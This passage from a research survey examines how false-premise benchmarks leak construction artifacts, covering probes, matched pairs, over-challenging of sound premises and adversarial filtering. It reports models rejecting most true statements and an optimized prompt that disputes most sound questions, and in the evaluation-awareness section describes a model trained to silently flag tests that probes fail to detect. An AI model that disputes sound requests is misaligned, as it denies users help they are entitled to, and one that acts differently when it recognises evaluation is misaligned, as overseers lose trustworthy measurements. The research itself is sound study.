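When Kamiński and colleagues did this with SelfAware, the probes' AUROC fell from about 0.995 to between 0.81 and 0.92. So the hidden states contain something about these questions that single words don't predict. The researchers also report an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on the questions the word counter had misclassified.

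The signal that survives could still come from wording. The map adds up the effects of individual words, so it can't remove cues that depend on their order or combination. This is a serious limitation for entity swaps. The map can subtract the usual effects of "Lennon" and "Liverpool", but not the effect of the two appearing together in a question about a death. Both the odd pairing and any knowledge of where Lennon died therefore remain. A few hundred questions are also too few to learn the effects of most words accurately.

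Residualization can also discard real evidence along with the artifact when a word predicts the label because of its meaning. Kamiński and colleagues say that residualization reduces the problem in SelfAware and KUQ but doesn't eliminate it, and that only a dataset with matched vocabulary would settle the question.

### Testing on questions made in a different way

A probe that relies on one dataset's artifacts should fail on a dataset without them, so researchers train a probe on one set and test it, unchanged, on another. This is a stronger control than residualization because the researcher doesn't have to know what the artifacts are, but it works only if the two sets don't share them. Kamiński and colleagues' word counter, trained on either SelfAware or KUQ, scored 0.89 to 0.91 on the other. Transfer between those two sets is therefore very weak evidence that a probe detects anything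 beyond the words themselves.

Wagner chose sets that are less alike. He used the same templates to write ordinary factual questions about invented countries and well-known real ones. These questions have little in common with the philosophical questions in SelfAware. A probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.76 on the country questions, and one trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. He ran this test only on Gemma 2 2B.

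Some of the signal evidently isn't specific to either dataset's vocabulary. But the country questions are easy to separate because the invented names never appear in the model's training data, while the real ones appear constantly. The model's confidence in its answer separated the invented countries from the real ones at 0.90, better than the transferred probe did. Both datasets also contrast ordinary trivia with something unusual, so a probe that detects unusual questions would transfer between them.

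Probes trained on SelfAware also worked on CREPE, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.70 across the five models. Those scores are close to those of probes trained on CREPE (0.69 to 0.73) and higher than that of a word counter trained on CREPE (0.59). CREPE contains no invented countries, and all its questions come from the same forum, so this result is probably Wagner's best evidence that a probe can detect more than patterns specific to one dataset.

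Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, derived a direction from maths and programming problems that have no valid answer, then applied it to FalseQA, the false-premise questions that Hu and colleagues collected. The AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.90. The high end is impressive because problems such as finding the cotangent of −540° share almost no vocabulary with questions about tigers' eggs. But the range is too wide to support a general claim, and the high scores could come from detecting oddness in general. In their main experiments, Du and Hu ignore a direction's sign when scoring it, so an AUROC can't fall below 0.5. If they did the same here, 0.59 is not far from chance.

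Failure to transfer is hard to interpret too, because the wording of questions can apparently mask a signal that two datasets share. Kamiński and colleagues' SelfAware probes scored 0.46 to 0.57 on maths problems with missing information. On their own, these scores suggest that the two kinds of question have nothing in common inside the model, but after residualization the score rose above 0.65 in three of the six models and reached 0.80 in one of them. Transfer also depends on the choice of layers. Between maths problems and questions about a passage, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 at one choice and from 0.38 to 0.94 at another. Kamiński and colleagues therefore leave open whether models represent these kinds of unanswerable question separately.

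### Matched pairs

The strongest of these controls is to build each sound item and its faulty counterpart so that they differ as little as possible. Topic, genre and most of the vocabulary are then the same for both labels, so a classifier that only counts words has few differences to use.

Kamiński and colleagues used two sets of this kind. SUM contains maths problems in their original form and with a small edit that makes them unanswerable. In their version of MuSiQue, each question appears once with the passages needed to answer it and once with a key passage replaced by a similar one that doesn't contain the answer. The word counter scored 0.24 on SUM and 0.48 on MuSiQue. Across these and two other sets of maths and passage questions, the probes scored 0.44 to 0.72 higher than the word counter.

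The word counter's score of 0.24 is well below chance, probably because the two versions of a problem were sometimes split between the training and test data. Namjoo and colleagues avoided this in their audit. If both versions were kept on the same side of the split, a word counter might be able to detect the edits. The score therefore shows only that the word counter failed under this particular split, not that the wording contains no cues.

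Du and Hu's maths and programming problems are also matched. Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction separated the possible problems from the impossible ones with an average AUROC of 0.939. To test whether length could explain such results, they used other maths problems on which length alone scored 0.500, and still got 0.799.

Before computing their direction, they removed the 100 directions along which the hidden states of the answerable problems vary most, which they take to represent topic, surface form and syntax. But a direction computed from only the removed part scored 0.890. If their interpretation is right, surface features separate the matched problems almost as well as the signal they were looking for. This could be because they built the impossible problems from only 24 categories, so the same kinds of error recur many times and a probe can learn,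 for example, what a division by zero looks like.

These matched sets contain no false premises about the world. A reader can see that a maths problem lacks a number, or that a passage doesn't mention something, without knowing any outside facts. The results therefore show that hidden states can reveal more than a word counter finds, but they don't show that a probe can detect a model's knowledge of where Lennon died.

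Wagner has a small set that comes closer, made up of groups of three items about countries' capitals, official languages or currencies. In each group, one item gives the correct answer for a well-known country, another gives a wrong answer of the same type for the same country, and the third concerns a country the model probably knows little about, such as Nauru. For Gemma 2 2B, he used features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into more specific components. With capitals, these features identified the unfamiliar countries with a score of 0.978, compared with 0.552 for the model's confidence. The score was 0.96 among 30 groups matched by population, so a country's prominence doesn't seem to explain the result.

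The items with wrong answers resemble false premises planted by swapping an entity. When Wagner combined capitals and languages and let the detector abstain, it erred in only one of the 51 groups it answered. But he chose those two relations after finding that the detector detected truth poorly for currencies, and he doesn't treat this as a main result. Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out that the detector relies on which names often appear together, since "France" appears with "Paris" far more often than with "Madrid".

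Matching can fail when a language model writes the pairs. Al Zami and colleagues had Claude write matched versions of their known and unknowable questions, and a text classifier still told the two apart 86% of the time, down from 95% for the unmatched questions.

### Using a probe to decide when to challenge

A probe may be useful for deciding when a model should question a premise, even if it doesn't detect knowledge. Wagner tested this on 120 CREPE questions with false presuppositions and 120 without, none of which he had used to train the probe. He set the threshold so that the probe flagged 35% of the questions, and for those alone he gave the model a prompt telling it to point out false assumptions. For comparison, he also used the prompt on every question and on a random 35%.

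| When the model gets the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B: false premises challenged | Llama-3.1-8B: sound premises challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: false premises challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: sound premises challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| At random | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| When the probe flags the question | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

With the probe, the difference between hits and false challenges rises from 17 points to 28 on Llama and from −2 to 25 on Qwen, but Llama then misses more than half of the false premises. Wagner's figures show a smaller improvement in the precision of the challenges than the rough tripling he reports. With equal numbers of false and sound premises, the share of Llama's challenges that are justified rises from 56% to 75%. In CREPE as a whole, only about a quarter of the questions have a false presupposition, and at that rate the share would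 rise from 30% to 50%.

The threshold may also need resetting for each new kind of question. Kamiński and colleagues used probes to decide when four models should decline to answer. They always tested a probe on a kind of question it hadn't been trained on. The probes raised the share of correct responses by 15 to 21 points over the models' normal behaviour, but a one-line instruction to abstain when appropriate did 5 to 9 points better than the probes. In the two models they examined more closely, the probe led the model to decline 94% to 99% of the maths problems and none of the questions in SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about passages. The probe usually ranked the questions within each set better than chance, but scores that indicated an unanswerable question in one set didn't indicate one in the other.

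A model can also challenge the right question and still give a wrong correction. Wagner used an automated check to compare Llama's explicit challenges with the corrections written by CREPE's annotators, and 53% of the challenges passed. The true share may be higher, because the check misses some correct answers that are worded differently. In other cases, the model confidently replaced the false premise with another falsehood.

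## How models treat sound premises beside planted ones

Evaluators who can't inspect a model's hidden states have to judge it by its replies. Its replies to sound premises show how much of its success at catching false ones comes from a tendency to challenge premises in general.

### How suspicion raises the score

Wang and colleagues tested five models on 300 pairs of questions from Syn-(QA)2. In one test, they turned each question's assumption into a statement and asked the model whether it was true. In another, they asked the model the whole question and had Gemini 3 Flash grade the reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the results when the models received no reference passages. A grade of 4 or 5 on a false-premise question counts as a correction, and 1 or 2 on a sound question counts as a dispute.

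| Model | False statements rejected | True statements rejected | False premises corrected | Sound questions disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 77% | 60% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 74% | 73% | 37% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 98% | 91% | 44% | 21% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 96% | 85% | 65% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 26% | 76% | 8% |

Gemma rejected the most false statements of the five models, but it also rejected 91% of the true ones. Reference passages didn't solve the problem. In 10 of the 12 settings with open-weight models, the model rejected over 90% of false statements and accepted fewer than half of the true ones. Gemini did best with web search, rejecting 94% of the false statements and accepting 76% of the true ones.

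Every model flagged fewer premises when it answered the whole question than when it judged the premise as a statement. For three of the four open-weight models, answering the question also widened the gap between the flag rates for false and sound premises. Qwen's gap was 18 points when it judged statements and 36 when it answered questions. Asking these three models to check a premise therefore made them flag more premises without making them better at telling false ones from sound ones.

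Wang and colleagues blame weak fact-checking, in which a model rejects whatever it can't prove. Working from memory, Llama accepted 23% of the true statements. It accepted 44% when given the four most relevant passages, but only 13% when given all the passages, possibly because the useful ones were harder to find. With four passages, Gemini accepted 68% of true statements when it answered directly but only 53% when it reasoned first. It rejected about as many false statements either way.

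Another of their experiments used Cancer-Myth, a set of patient questions that a language model wrote from common cancer myths and that physicians checked. An automatic optimizer rewrote Gemini's instructions to improve its grades on the false-premise questions alone. The share of false premises that Gemini fully corrected rose from 29% to 97%, but the share of sound questions it answered without any objection fell from 100% to 21%. When the optimizer used both kinds of question, Gemini fully corrected 50% of the false premises and answered 96% of the sound questions without objection. On a benchmark made only of false premises, the instructions optimized for false premises alone would score far higher than those optimized for both.

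Ordinary users would probably prefer instructions that were not optimized on false premises alone. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real questions from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and found false premises in about 13. Weighting the grades by that share gives about 4.6 out of 5 for both the original instructions and those optimized on both kinds of question, but 2.9 for those optimized on false premises alone. This last set would beat the original instructions only if nearly half of all questions had false premises. Wang and colleagues also found that simply answering the question was the best method on average across the settings they tried.

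With a sample of only 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. The annotators skipped questions they couldn't judge without specialist knowledge, and false premises may be more common in those. The weighting also treats a needless objection and a missed error as equally bad. Someone supervising work they don't understand might accept many needless objections to catch one serious mistake, but they would need some way to tell which objections were justified. If 13% of premises were false, only about 16% of Llama's rejections in the statement test would be justified, and 35% of Gemini's.

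Cancer-Myth also provides a clear case of a model learning a construction artifact. Wang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5 7B on Cancer-Myth's false premises and on sound questions from ARC-DA. In the test, the model corrected 89% of the false premises about cancer, but it also disputed all 100 of the sound questions about cancer. It had apparently learned to dispute any question that looked like one from Cancer-Myth, as the sound cancer questions did. If the sound test questions had come from ARC-DA, like those used in training, the model would probably have seemed excellent.

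### Sound requests with the evidence supplied

In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) found far fewer false challenges. Their benchmark tests whether a model that recommends books, films, news, products or local businesses notices faults in a request. The model receives information about a user's past choices and the available items, then the request. GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a sound request that fitted this information, then altered it to introduce one fault. In one pair, the sound request correctly names The New Press as a book's publisher, and the altered one names Harvard University Press.

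Eleven models responded to 400 such pairs, which gave 4,400 responses to sound requests and 4,400 to altered ones. They wrongly challenged 24 of the sound requests (0.55%) and caught the fault in 2,176 of the altered ones (49.45%). Chen and colleagues conclude that general suspicion is unlikely to explain the detections. The figures support this conclusion, because a model that disputed requests at random would challenge both versions about equally often.

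The false-challenge rate is much lower than in Wang and colleagues' tests, partly because the models could look up the publisher in the information provided. Models that judged Syn-(QA)2 statements without passages had to confirm each fact from memory. Chen and colleagues also didn't ask for a verdict on each premise, so a model had to raise any problem unprompted. The 0.55% rate probably doesn't apply to requests whose premises a model can't look up.

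The overall detection rate also combines very different faults. On the full benchmark of 4,623 altered requests, models noticed only 10% of those that lacked necessary information, such as a request for a weight bench that didn't specify how much weight it had to hold. These requests contain no false premise. Requests that contradicted themselves or the information provided are closer to planted false premises, and models caught 63% of them.

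### Why unedited controls leave artifacts possible

In each RPCBench pair, only the faulty request went through the step that introduced the fault, so only that request can contain traces of it. A model that relied on such traces would get the same results as one that compared each request with the information provided. The sound requests therefore rule out the possibility that a model succeeds by objecting to every request, but not that it succeeds by detecting construction artifacts.

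One of the printed examples contains a trace of this sort. The user has read many articles about Michael Bloomberg's campaign, and the sound request mentions this interest before asking for updates on other Democratic candidates. The altered request instead begins by saying that the user has never been interested in political news, which contradicts their reading history, but still asks for the updates. A model could detect the mismatch between the two halves of the request without looking at the history. The change of publisher leaves no such mismatch, so a model has to know the publisher or look it up.

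Some evidence suggests that models did use the information in their prompts. When Chen and colleagues removed irrelevant details from this information in 400 cases, a combined score for detecting, diagnosing and handling the fault rose from 0.53 to 0.67. The requests stayed the same, so a model that relied only on their wording should have been unaffected, although a shorter prompt might also make odd wording easier to notice. Models that detected a fault also usually identified its cause, and nine of the 11 scored between 0.88 and 0.92 out of 1 for this. A model might find the right phrase from odd wording, but it couldn't work out from that wording which publisher the catalogue lists.

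Sham edits, which add a true premise instead of a false one, would directly test whether models detect planted faults from the editing itself. In another pair, the user wants to have brunch at a restaurant called First Watch on Sunday, and the listing gives its Sunday hours as 7:00 to 14:30. The altered request says the restaurant is closed on Sundays and asks for alternatives. For a sham edit, the same language model could instead add that the restaurant closes at 14:30 on Sundays and ask whether that leaves enough time for brunch. If the tested models challenged sham-edited requests as rarely as unedited ones, they wouldn't be detecting the faults from the editing itself. If they challenged 20% of sham-edited requests, the difference between the rates of correct and false challenges would fall from 49 percentage points to about 29.

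RPCBench also allows a control that is impossible when the facts exist only in a model's memory. A researcher could leave the altered request unchanged and edit the listing so that First Watch is closed on Sundays. The request would then be sound, and any model that still challenged it would be reacting to something other than a conflict with the listing. The original request to visit on Sunday morning would become faulty under the new listing. Using both requests with both listings would make every feature of the wording equally common in sound and faulty items.

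*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) used less closely matched controls. It tested the small on-device model that Apple makes available to app developers. The model gave confident, made-up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises and refused one of 150 answerable questions (0.7%), so blanket caution can't explain the 30.9% of false premises that it avoided. But the two sets differ in size, so not every question can have its own match in the other set. Some of the false-premise questions also concern things that don't exist, and questions about real but obscure things would control for the unfamiliar names. The grading counted any refusal of a false-premise question as a success, whether or not the model identified the problem.

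The same model refused 18.4% of 310 harmless requests to summarize a text, so a low refusal rate on one kind of sound request doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. Three other small models gave confident, made-up answers to only 7% to 26% of the false-premise questions. These rates alone don't show that the three models recognize false premises better, because general caution or lower stated confidence would also reduce the rates.

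In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) treated sound and false items more equally. They collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. For most of them, a language model followed the same instructions to turn true and false claims into requests, which ranged from neutral questions to demands for an article supporting the claim. Any patterns the model introduced should therefore appear in both kinds of request, although the claims may still contain traces of how people wrote them.

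Even with reasoning turned on, the six models tested failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. Reasoning raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on false claims from 54.7% to 67.2% but lowered its accuracy on true ones from 76.8% to 69.8%, so some of the apparent gain came from agreeing less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained only 1.6 points on false claims but 12.4 on true ones. In a test with only false claims, Qwen would have appeared to improve much more than Gemini, although Gemini improved more overall.

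### When a model says that a question looks like a test

A model's written reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the question looks like a test item, which could show which cue the model detected. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used a language model to find these remarks in the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B. The remarks appeared in 43% of responses to TruthfulQA and 34.5% of responses to MMLU, a set of exam questions, compared with 7.5% for WildChat.

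Suspicions about the user's intentions, counted separately, appeared in 2.5% of responses to TruthfulQA and 29.5% of responses to a set of prompts meant to get around safety rules. So the model tended to mention the style of factual questions and the possible motive behind harmful requests.

Recognizing the style of a TruthfulQA question could help a model answer it, because many of the right answers are denials. But none of the datasets that Donnelly and colleagues used consists of planted false premises, so the 43% figure can't be applied to datasets that do. A remark that something looks like a test question also doesn't show whether the format, the subject or some odd wording prompted it. A remark that a name seems out of place would be much more informative about construction artifacts.

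A model can notice that it is being evaluated without remarking on it. Donnelly and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models, which Anthropic published in a system card, its report on a model's testing. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the rate of spontaneous remarks about being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. When the testers asked afterwards whether the interaction had been an evaluation, the rate of correctly identifying one rose from 12.5% to 45.5%.

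Donnelly and colleagues then trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The model printed the sign in 99.9% of responses on TruthfulQA and 14.8% on WildChat. It called the TruthfulQA item a test question in only 20% of responses. The 99.9% probably overstates how often the original model identifies a test, because the training examples included answers to benchmark questions with the sign attached. Still, the result shows that a model can respond to a prompt's resemblance to a test without mentioning it.

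Probes don't yet fill this gap. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes separated evaluation prompts from ordinary ones in six open-weight models, with an AUROC above 0.7. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites a finding by Devbunova that probes trained to tell benchmarks from chats mainly track the prompt's format. Donnelly and colleagues applied ten probes and two other methods to their trained model, and none reliably predicted when it would print the sign.

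Even when a model names a cue, the cue may not have affected its answer. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing remarks about being evaluated had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, while other experiments found larger effects on safety-related behaviour. A model's final answer can also omit a fault that its reasoning identified. Among the seven models in RPCBench that provided their reasoning, this happened in 27% of the cases where the reasoning identified a fault in the altered request.

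*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) examines whether models' reasoning discloses a cue's influence. Reasoning can mention a user's preference and then follow it without stating the decision, so counting mentions would overstate how fully the reasoning discloses that influence. In the paper's experiments, the reasoning stated an intention to follow a preference more often when the cue was explicit than when it was implicit. Construction artifacts are implicit, so models' reasoning may seldom disclose their use. Remarks about being evaluated were rare, staying below 5% in every condition for 11 of the 15 models.

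A model's stated reason is therefore better treated as a hypothesis to test. If a model's stated reason for suspecting a trap is the way the sentence about First Watch being closed begins, a researcher could begin a true premise the same way and see whether the model challenges that too. The researcher could then reword the false premise and see whether the model still catches the error.

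## How adversarial filtering removes cues, and what else it removes

Adversarial filtering can remove cues the researcher hasn't thought of, whereas rewording a request only tests cues the researcher already suspects. The researcher trains a classifier to predict the labels, finds the items it gets right, and replaces or deletes them until the patterns it learned no longer predict the labels. But the filter removes an item whether the classifier got it right because of a giveaway phrase or because it had access to the relevant fact.

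### Replacing easy items while building a dataset

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced adversarial filtering to build *SWAG*, a multiple-choice test about what happens next in a video. One question begins with a woman on stage taking a seat at the piano. The correct ending, in which she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", comes from the video's real caption, and a language model wrote the three wrong ones. Because the right and wrong answers came from different sources, some artifacts were almost inevitable.

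The filter worked as follows:

1. A language model wrote 1,023 possible endings for each scene, and nine of these went into a working set with the real ending.
2. A program split the scenes at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trained a classifier to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the test part, it looked for generated endings that the classifier had scored below the real one. It replaced two of these per scene with unused endings that the classifier scored higher.
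4. It repeated the last two steps with new random splits.

The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. Every round used a new split, so accuracy had to fall across the dataset and not just on one test set.

Zellers and colleagues deliberately gave the classifier, a combination of four small models, little knowledge. The first model used only the lengths and a measure of how predictable the text was. The second averaged the meanings of the words, and the third used short runs of words. The fourth kept the 100 most common words and replaced the rest with their parts of speech, so "horse" and "hose" both became nouns. Making the first model fail wasn't enough to make the combination fail, which suggests that length and predictability were only some of the cues. The team chose not to filter out events unlikely in any context, such as riding a horse using a hose, because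 they wanted to remove only differences in style.

Crowd workers then checked the surviving endings and rated 33.3% of the generated ones as likely and 9.1% as gibberish. The first figure shows a weakness of the method, since a filter that selects the most convincing generated endings will also select some that are not wrong. *HellaSwag* (2019), the successor to SWAG, also relies on people to remove generated endings that seem realistic.

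The same procedure could be used for entity swaps. A program could list hundreds of wrong answers for where Lennon died and keep replacing the ones that the classifier detects. The *Mona Lisa* would probably be replaced early, and Liverpool would probably remain. The dataset would keep the fact about Lennon's death whichever answer remained. But premises that are accidentally true, such as one naming an actor who was in a film but is missing from the knowledge graph's cast list, would be especially likely to remain.

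Le Bras and colleagues object to replacing items for three reasons. The researcher needs a way to produce new items, a classifier may still learn to tell machine-written items from human ones, and retraining a large model in every round takes a lot of compute. They instead studied a method that only deletes items.

### Deleting easy items afterwards

Their method, AFLite, starts from a finished dataset:

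1. Train a language model on a small sample of the data, 10% in the case of SNLI, and set that sample aside. Use the model to turn each remaining item into an embedding, a list of numbers that then stays fixed.
2. Split the items at random many times. For each split, train a linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its predictions that were correct when it was in the held-out part.
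4. Delete the items with the highest scores, up to a set number per round, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
5. Repeat with the remaining items. Stop when a round finds fewer items above the threshold than the set number, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

If an item is held out in 40 splits and the classifiers label it correctly in 38, its predictability score is 0.95. Computing the score doesn't require knowing what made the item easy. Filtering in repeated rounds matters. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of SNLI items in a single pass with one model, the remaining items were noticeably easier than those AFLite kept.

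The first test of AFLite used artificial data with planted cues. The points lay in concentric circles, and each point's label depended on its circle, a pattern a linear classifier can't learn. For 75% of the points, extra features gave the label away. AFLite deleted most of these points. The remaining data was again hard for a linear classifier but still solvable for one that could learn circular boundaries.

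The table shows the effect of filtering SNLI with embeddings from RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT. Filtering cut the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000, so the models were also trained on a random sample of 92,000 items.

| Who or what labels the sentences | Original SNLI | Random sample of the same size | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa without the captions | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
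| A model that uses only links between words and labels | 54.5% | 52.0% | 41.9% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 30 points after filtering, and the smaller training set explains only about 4 of those points. The other 26 may not all come from artifacts, because deleting whatever a model finds easy lowers its score even if every item is sound. People's accuracy also fell by about 10 points, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove items that are genuinely easy.

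The filter also left some cues behind. Without the captions, RoBERTa still labelled 48.5% of the filtered items correctly, while random guessing would get about a third right if the three labels were still equally common.

Tests on other data give better evidence that AFLite removes cues. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a less heavily filtered version of SNLI, with 182,000 items, and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to share most of their words. The model scored 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5% on the three kinds of pair in HANS, compared with 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% after training on all of SNLI. Training on a random sample of 182,000 items gave even lower scores. So the model trained on filtered data relied less on shared words, although it had seen only a third as many examples as the model trained on all of SNLI. Filtering made little difference on several other test sets.

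### Deleting pairs for stated reasons

AFLite's embeddings contain much more than style, and a researcher can't easily tell why it deleted an item. Namjoo and colleagues therefore built a filter, Audit-Prune, around the six style features of their audit. It works on pairs of a true and a false answer to the same question, and gives pair i the score

b_i = Σ |β_f| × |Δz_{i,f}|

Here Δz_{i,f} is the difference between the true and the false answer on feature f, measured in standard deviations, and β_f is the weight that the audit's classifier gives that feature. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset does on average. In TruthfulQA, for example, true answers tend to contain more negations than false ones, so negation adds to a pair's score only when the true answer has more of them.

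Audit-Prune deletes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier, recalculates all the scores and repeats the audit. It stops when the AUROC falls to a chosen limit, here 0.53. It then puts back each deleted pair that doesn't push the AUROC above the limit, repeating this until it can't restore any more. This step often recovers 50 or more pairs. Recalculating the scores is essential, because when Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and deleted them in that order, the AUROC never fell below 0.583.

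After filtering, 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs remained, and the six features' AUROC for separating true from false answers fell from 0.715 to 0.528. When AFLite cut the dataset to the same size instead, the AUROC was 0.603. Random deletion left it at 0.715.

This comparison favours Audit-Prune because it minimizes the same six features used to measure the result. AFLite may have removed other cues that the audit can't detect. Namjoo and colleagues say that a low score limits only the leakage their features can express. Even by that measure, a little leakage remains, since only 4.8% of random label swaps gave a result as strong as 0.528.

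Deletion didn't change the ranking of models much. Across 14 models, the correlation between their ranks on the full and cleaned datasets was 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size. About 8% of the random subsets changed the ranking more than the deletion did.

Namjoo and colleagues also checked whether classifiers trained on the cleaned pairs rely less on style. On the 131 test pairs with reversed cues, eight of their nine classifiers did better after training on the cleaned pairs than after training on the full dataset, and the number scoring below 50% fell from five to two. The worst score rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, and the average rose from 48.6% to 58.5%. Training on random subsets of 476 pairs gave an average of 42.9%, so the gain came from which pairs were removed rather than from the smaller training set.

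On the 131 pairs written without regard to style, average accuracy fell slightly, from 62.9% to 60.6%, and no classifier's accuracy changed significantly. But these pairs are a weak test of whether a classifier detects truth, because a language model wrote them too, and its true and false answers evidently differ in style. A classifier trained on the cleaned pairs using only the six style features got 67.9% of the 131 pairs right, more than any of the nine classifiers trained on the same cleaned pairs.

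### Whether a filtered test is fair to the model that filtered it

Le Bras and colleagues used RoBERTa's embeddings to filter SNLI with AFLite, then tested RoBERTa on the filtered version, where it scored 62.6%. It scored higher on versions filtered with weaker models: 71.4% with BERT and 78.9% with an older model. Filtering with RoBERTa may have removed more cues, or it may have kept the items that happen to be hard for RoBERTa.

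In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) separated these explanations by using 18 pretrained models in turn as the adversary, the model whose embeddings guide the filter. They adapted AFLite to train its classifiers only on training data and then remove easy items from the test data. They applied it to SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice commonsense datasets, and evaluated separately trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered set.

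Stronger adversaries made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on unfiltered MultiNLI, but none scored above 45% on the version filtered with the strongest adversary. Filtering hurt the adversary's own model family more than the others. When a model was tested on data filtered with the same pretrained model, its rank never improved and usually fell by several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which could not rank any lower.

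The rest of the ranking also changed with the choice of adversary. Phang and colleagues point out that this is partly to be expected, because when all the scores lie between about 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places.

Phang and colleagues also found that filtering concentrates disputed items. Five crowd workers had labelled each test item in SNLI and MultiNLI. The items that AFLite deleted in its first round had very high agreement, while agreement among the remaining items fell as the adversary got stronger. Items with low agreement may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different adversaries, which might spread the disadvantage more evenly across models but wouldn't solve the problem of disputed labels. They saw similar signs of unfairness in datasets that people had written to defeat a particular model.

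### What changes when the test is about facts

Filtering has a more basic problem with false premises, because they test whether a model uses a fact it already knows, whereas SNLI items give the model both of the sentences whose relation it must judge. A filter that deletes every planted item a well-informed model gets right will delete the items whose facts the model knows and leave only those whose facts it doesn't know.

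The earlier example can show how large the effect is. Model A knows the facts for 300 of 1,000 planted items. The cue appears in 60% of items, whether or not A knows the fact. Model B also knows the facts for 300 items, including 200 that A knows. Each model disputes an item if it knows the fact or if the item contains the cue.

| Filter | Items left | Disputed by A | Disputed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
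| None | 1,000 | 72% | 72% |
| Delete items that contain the cue | 400 | 30% | 30% |
| Delete items that A disputes | 280 | 0% | 14% |

The second row is accurate for both models. The filter based on A also removes every cue, but it makes A appear to know nothing and B look better than A, although they know equally many facts. This example shows the cause of the unfairness that Phang and colleagues measured.

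A filter model that knows more facts also leaves a higher proportion of errors in the dataset. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 "false" premises are accidentally true. Knowing the facts gives the filter model no reason to dispute these, so it deletes them only when it detects the cue, and 8 survive. If it knows 30% of the other facts, these 8 make up about 3% of the remaining items. If it knows 90%, they make up 17%. A model that correctly accepts these premises will be marked wrong.

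Namjoo and colleagues raise a version of this objection to filters that delete any item a language model can answer from the options alone. They argue that on pairs of true and false answers, such a filter mostly detects the model's knowledge of the world rather than surface form.

It is less clear how much knowledge AFLite would remove. Its linear classifiers learn from other items, and labelled questions about other people would not teach them where Lennon died. They could use that fact only if the embedding contained some general signal that a premise is false. Probes find a moderate signal of this kind in CREPE's questions, though it may reflect implausibility as much as knowledge. An embedding model with little factual knowledge would give AFLite less to use.

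The purpose of the test suggests checking what the model knows before filtering for cues. Yuan and colleagues used such a check, keeping a fact only if the model under test could state it when asked directly. After this check, no unknown facts remain, so even a filter that deletes items the model disputes would select cases in which the model knows the fact but doesn't mention it. Those cases are useful for studying the failure, though they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

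### Filters that know little

The safer filters are those that couldn't recognize the fact if they tried. Each has gaps of its own:

| Filter | Cues it can remove | Cues it misses | Knowledge it may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six style features | Length, negation, hedging | Most traces of an entity swap | Almost none |
| Word counts | Stock phrases, frames found under one label, differences in topic | Word order and unusual pairings of names | A little, such as that suns don't have eyes |
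| Any classifier, with names and dates masked | Awkward grammar, leftover words, frames | Unusual pairings, impossible dates, odd-looking invented names | Very little |
| A small language model | Unusual pairings, stiff wording, some impossible dates | Subtler cues that only a larger model detects | Well-known facts |

Masking names is similar to what Zellers and colleagues did when they replaced uncommon words with their parts of speech. A filter run on the masked questions would catch the extra "the" in a question about where the *Mona Lisa* died. But it would keep the question about Anne Frank and Goethe, because "Which year did PERSON give birth to PERSON?" has nothing wrong with it. A simple rule that compares the birth dates in Wikidata would be a better way to remove that question.

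Word counts give no reason to delete anything when every frame and name is equally common under both labels, even if awkward combinations of ordinary words remain.

A small language model could detect unusual pairings, which the other three filters miss. But it would also have learned many famous facts, so it would delete the questions about Lennon and keep those about obscure people. One remedy would be to ask the small model about each fact and let it delete only the items whose facts it can't answer correctly. If it can't give Bach's place of death but still flags the question that places his death in New York, it must be using something other than that fact. But items about facts it has learned would go unfiltered.

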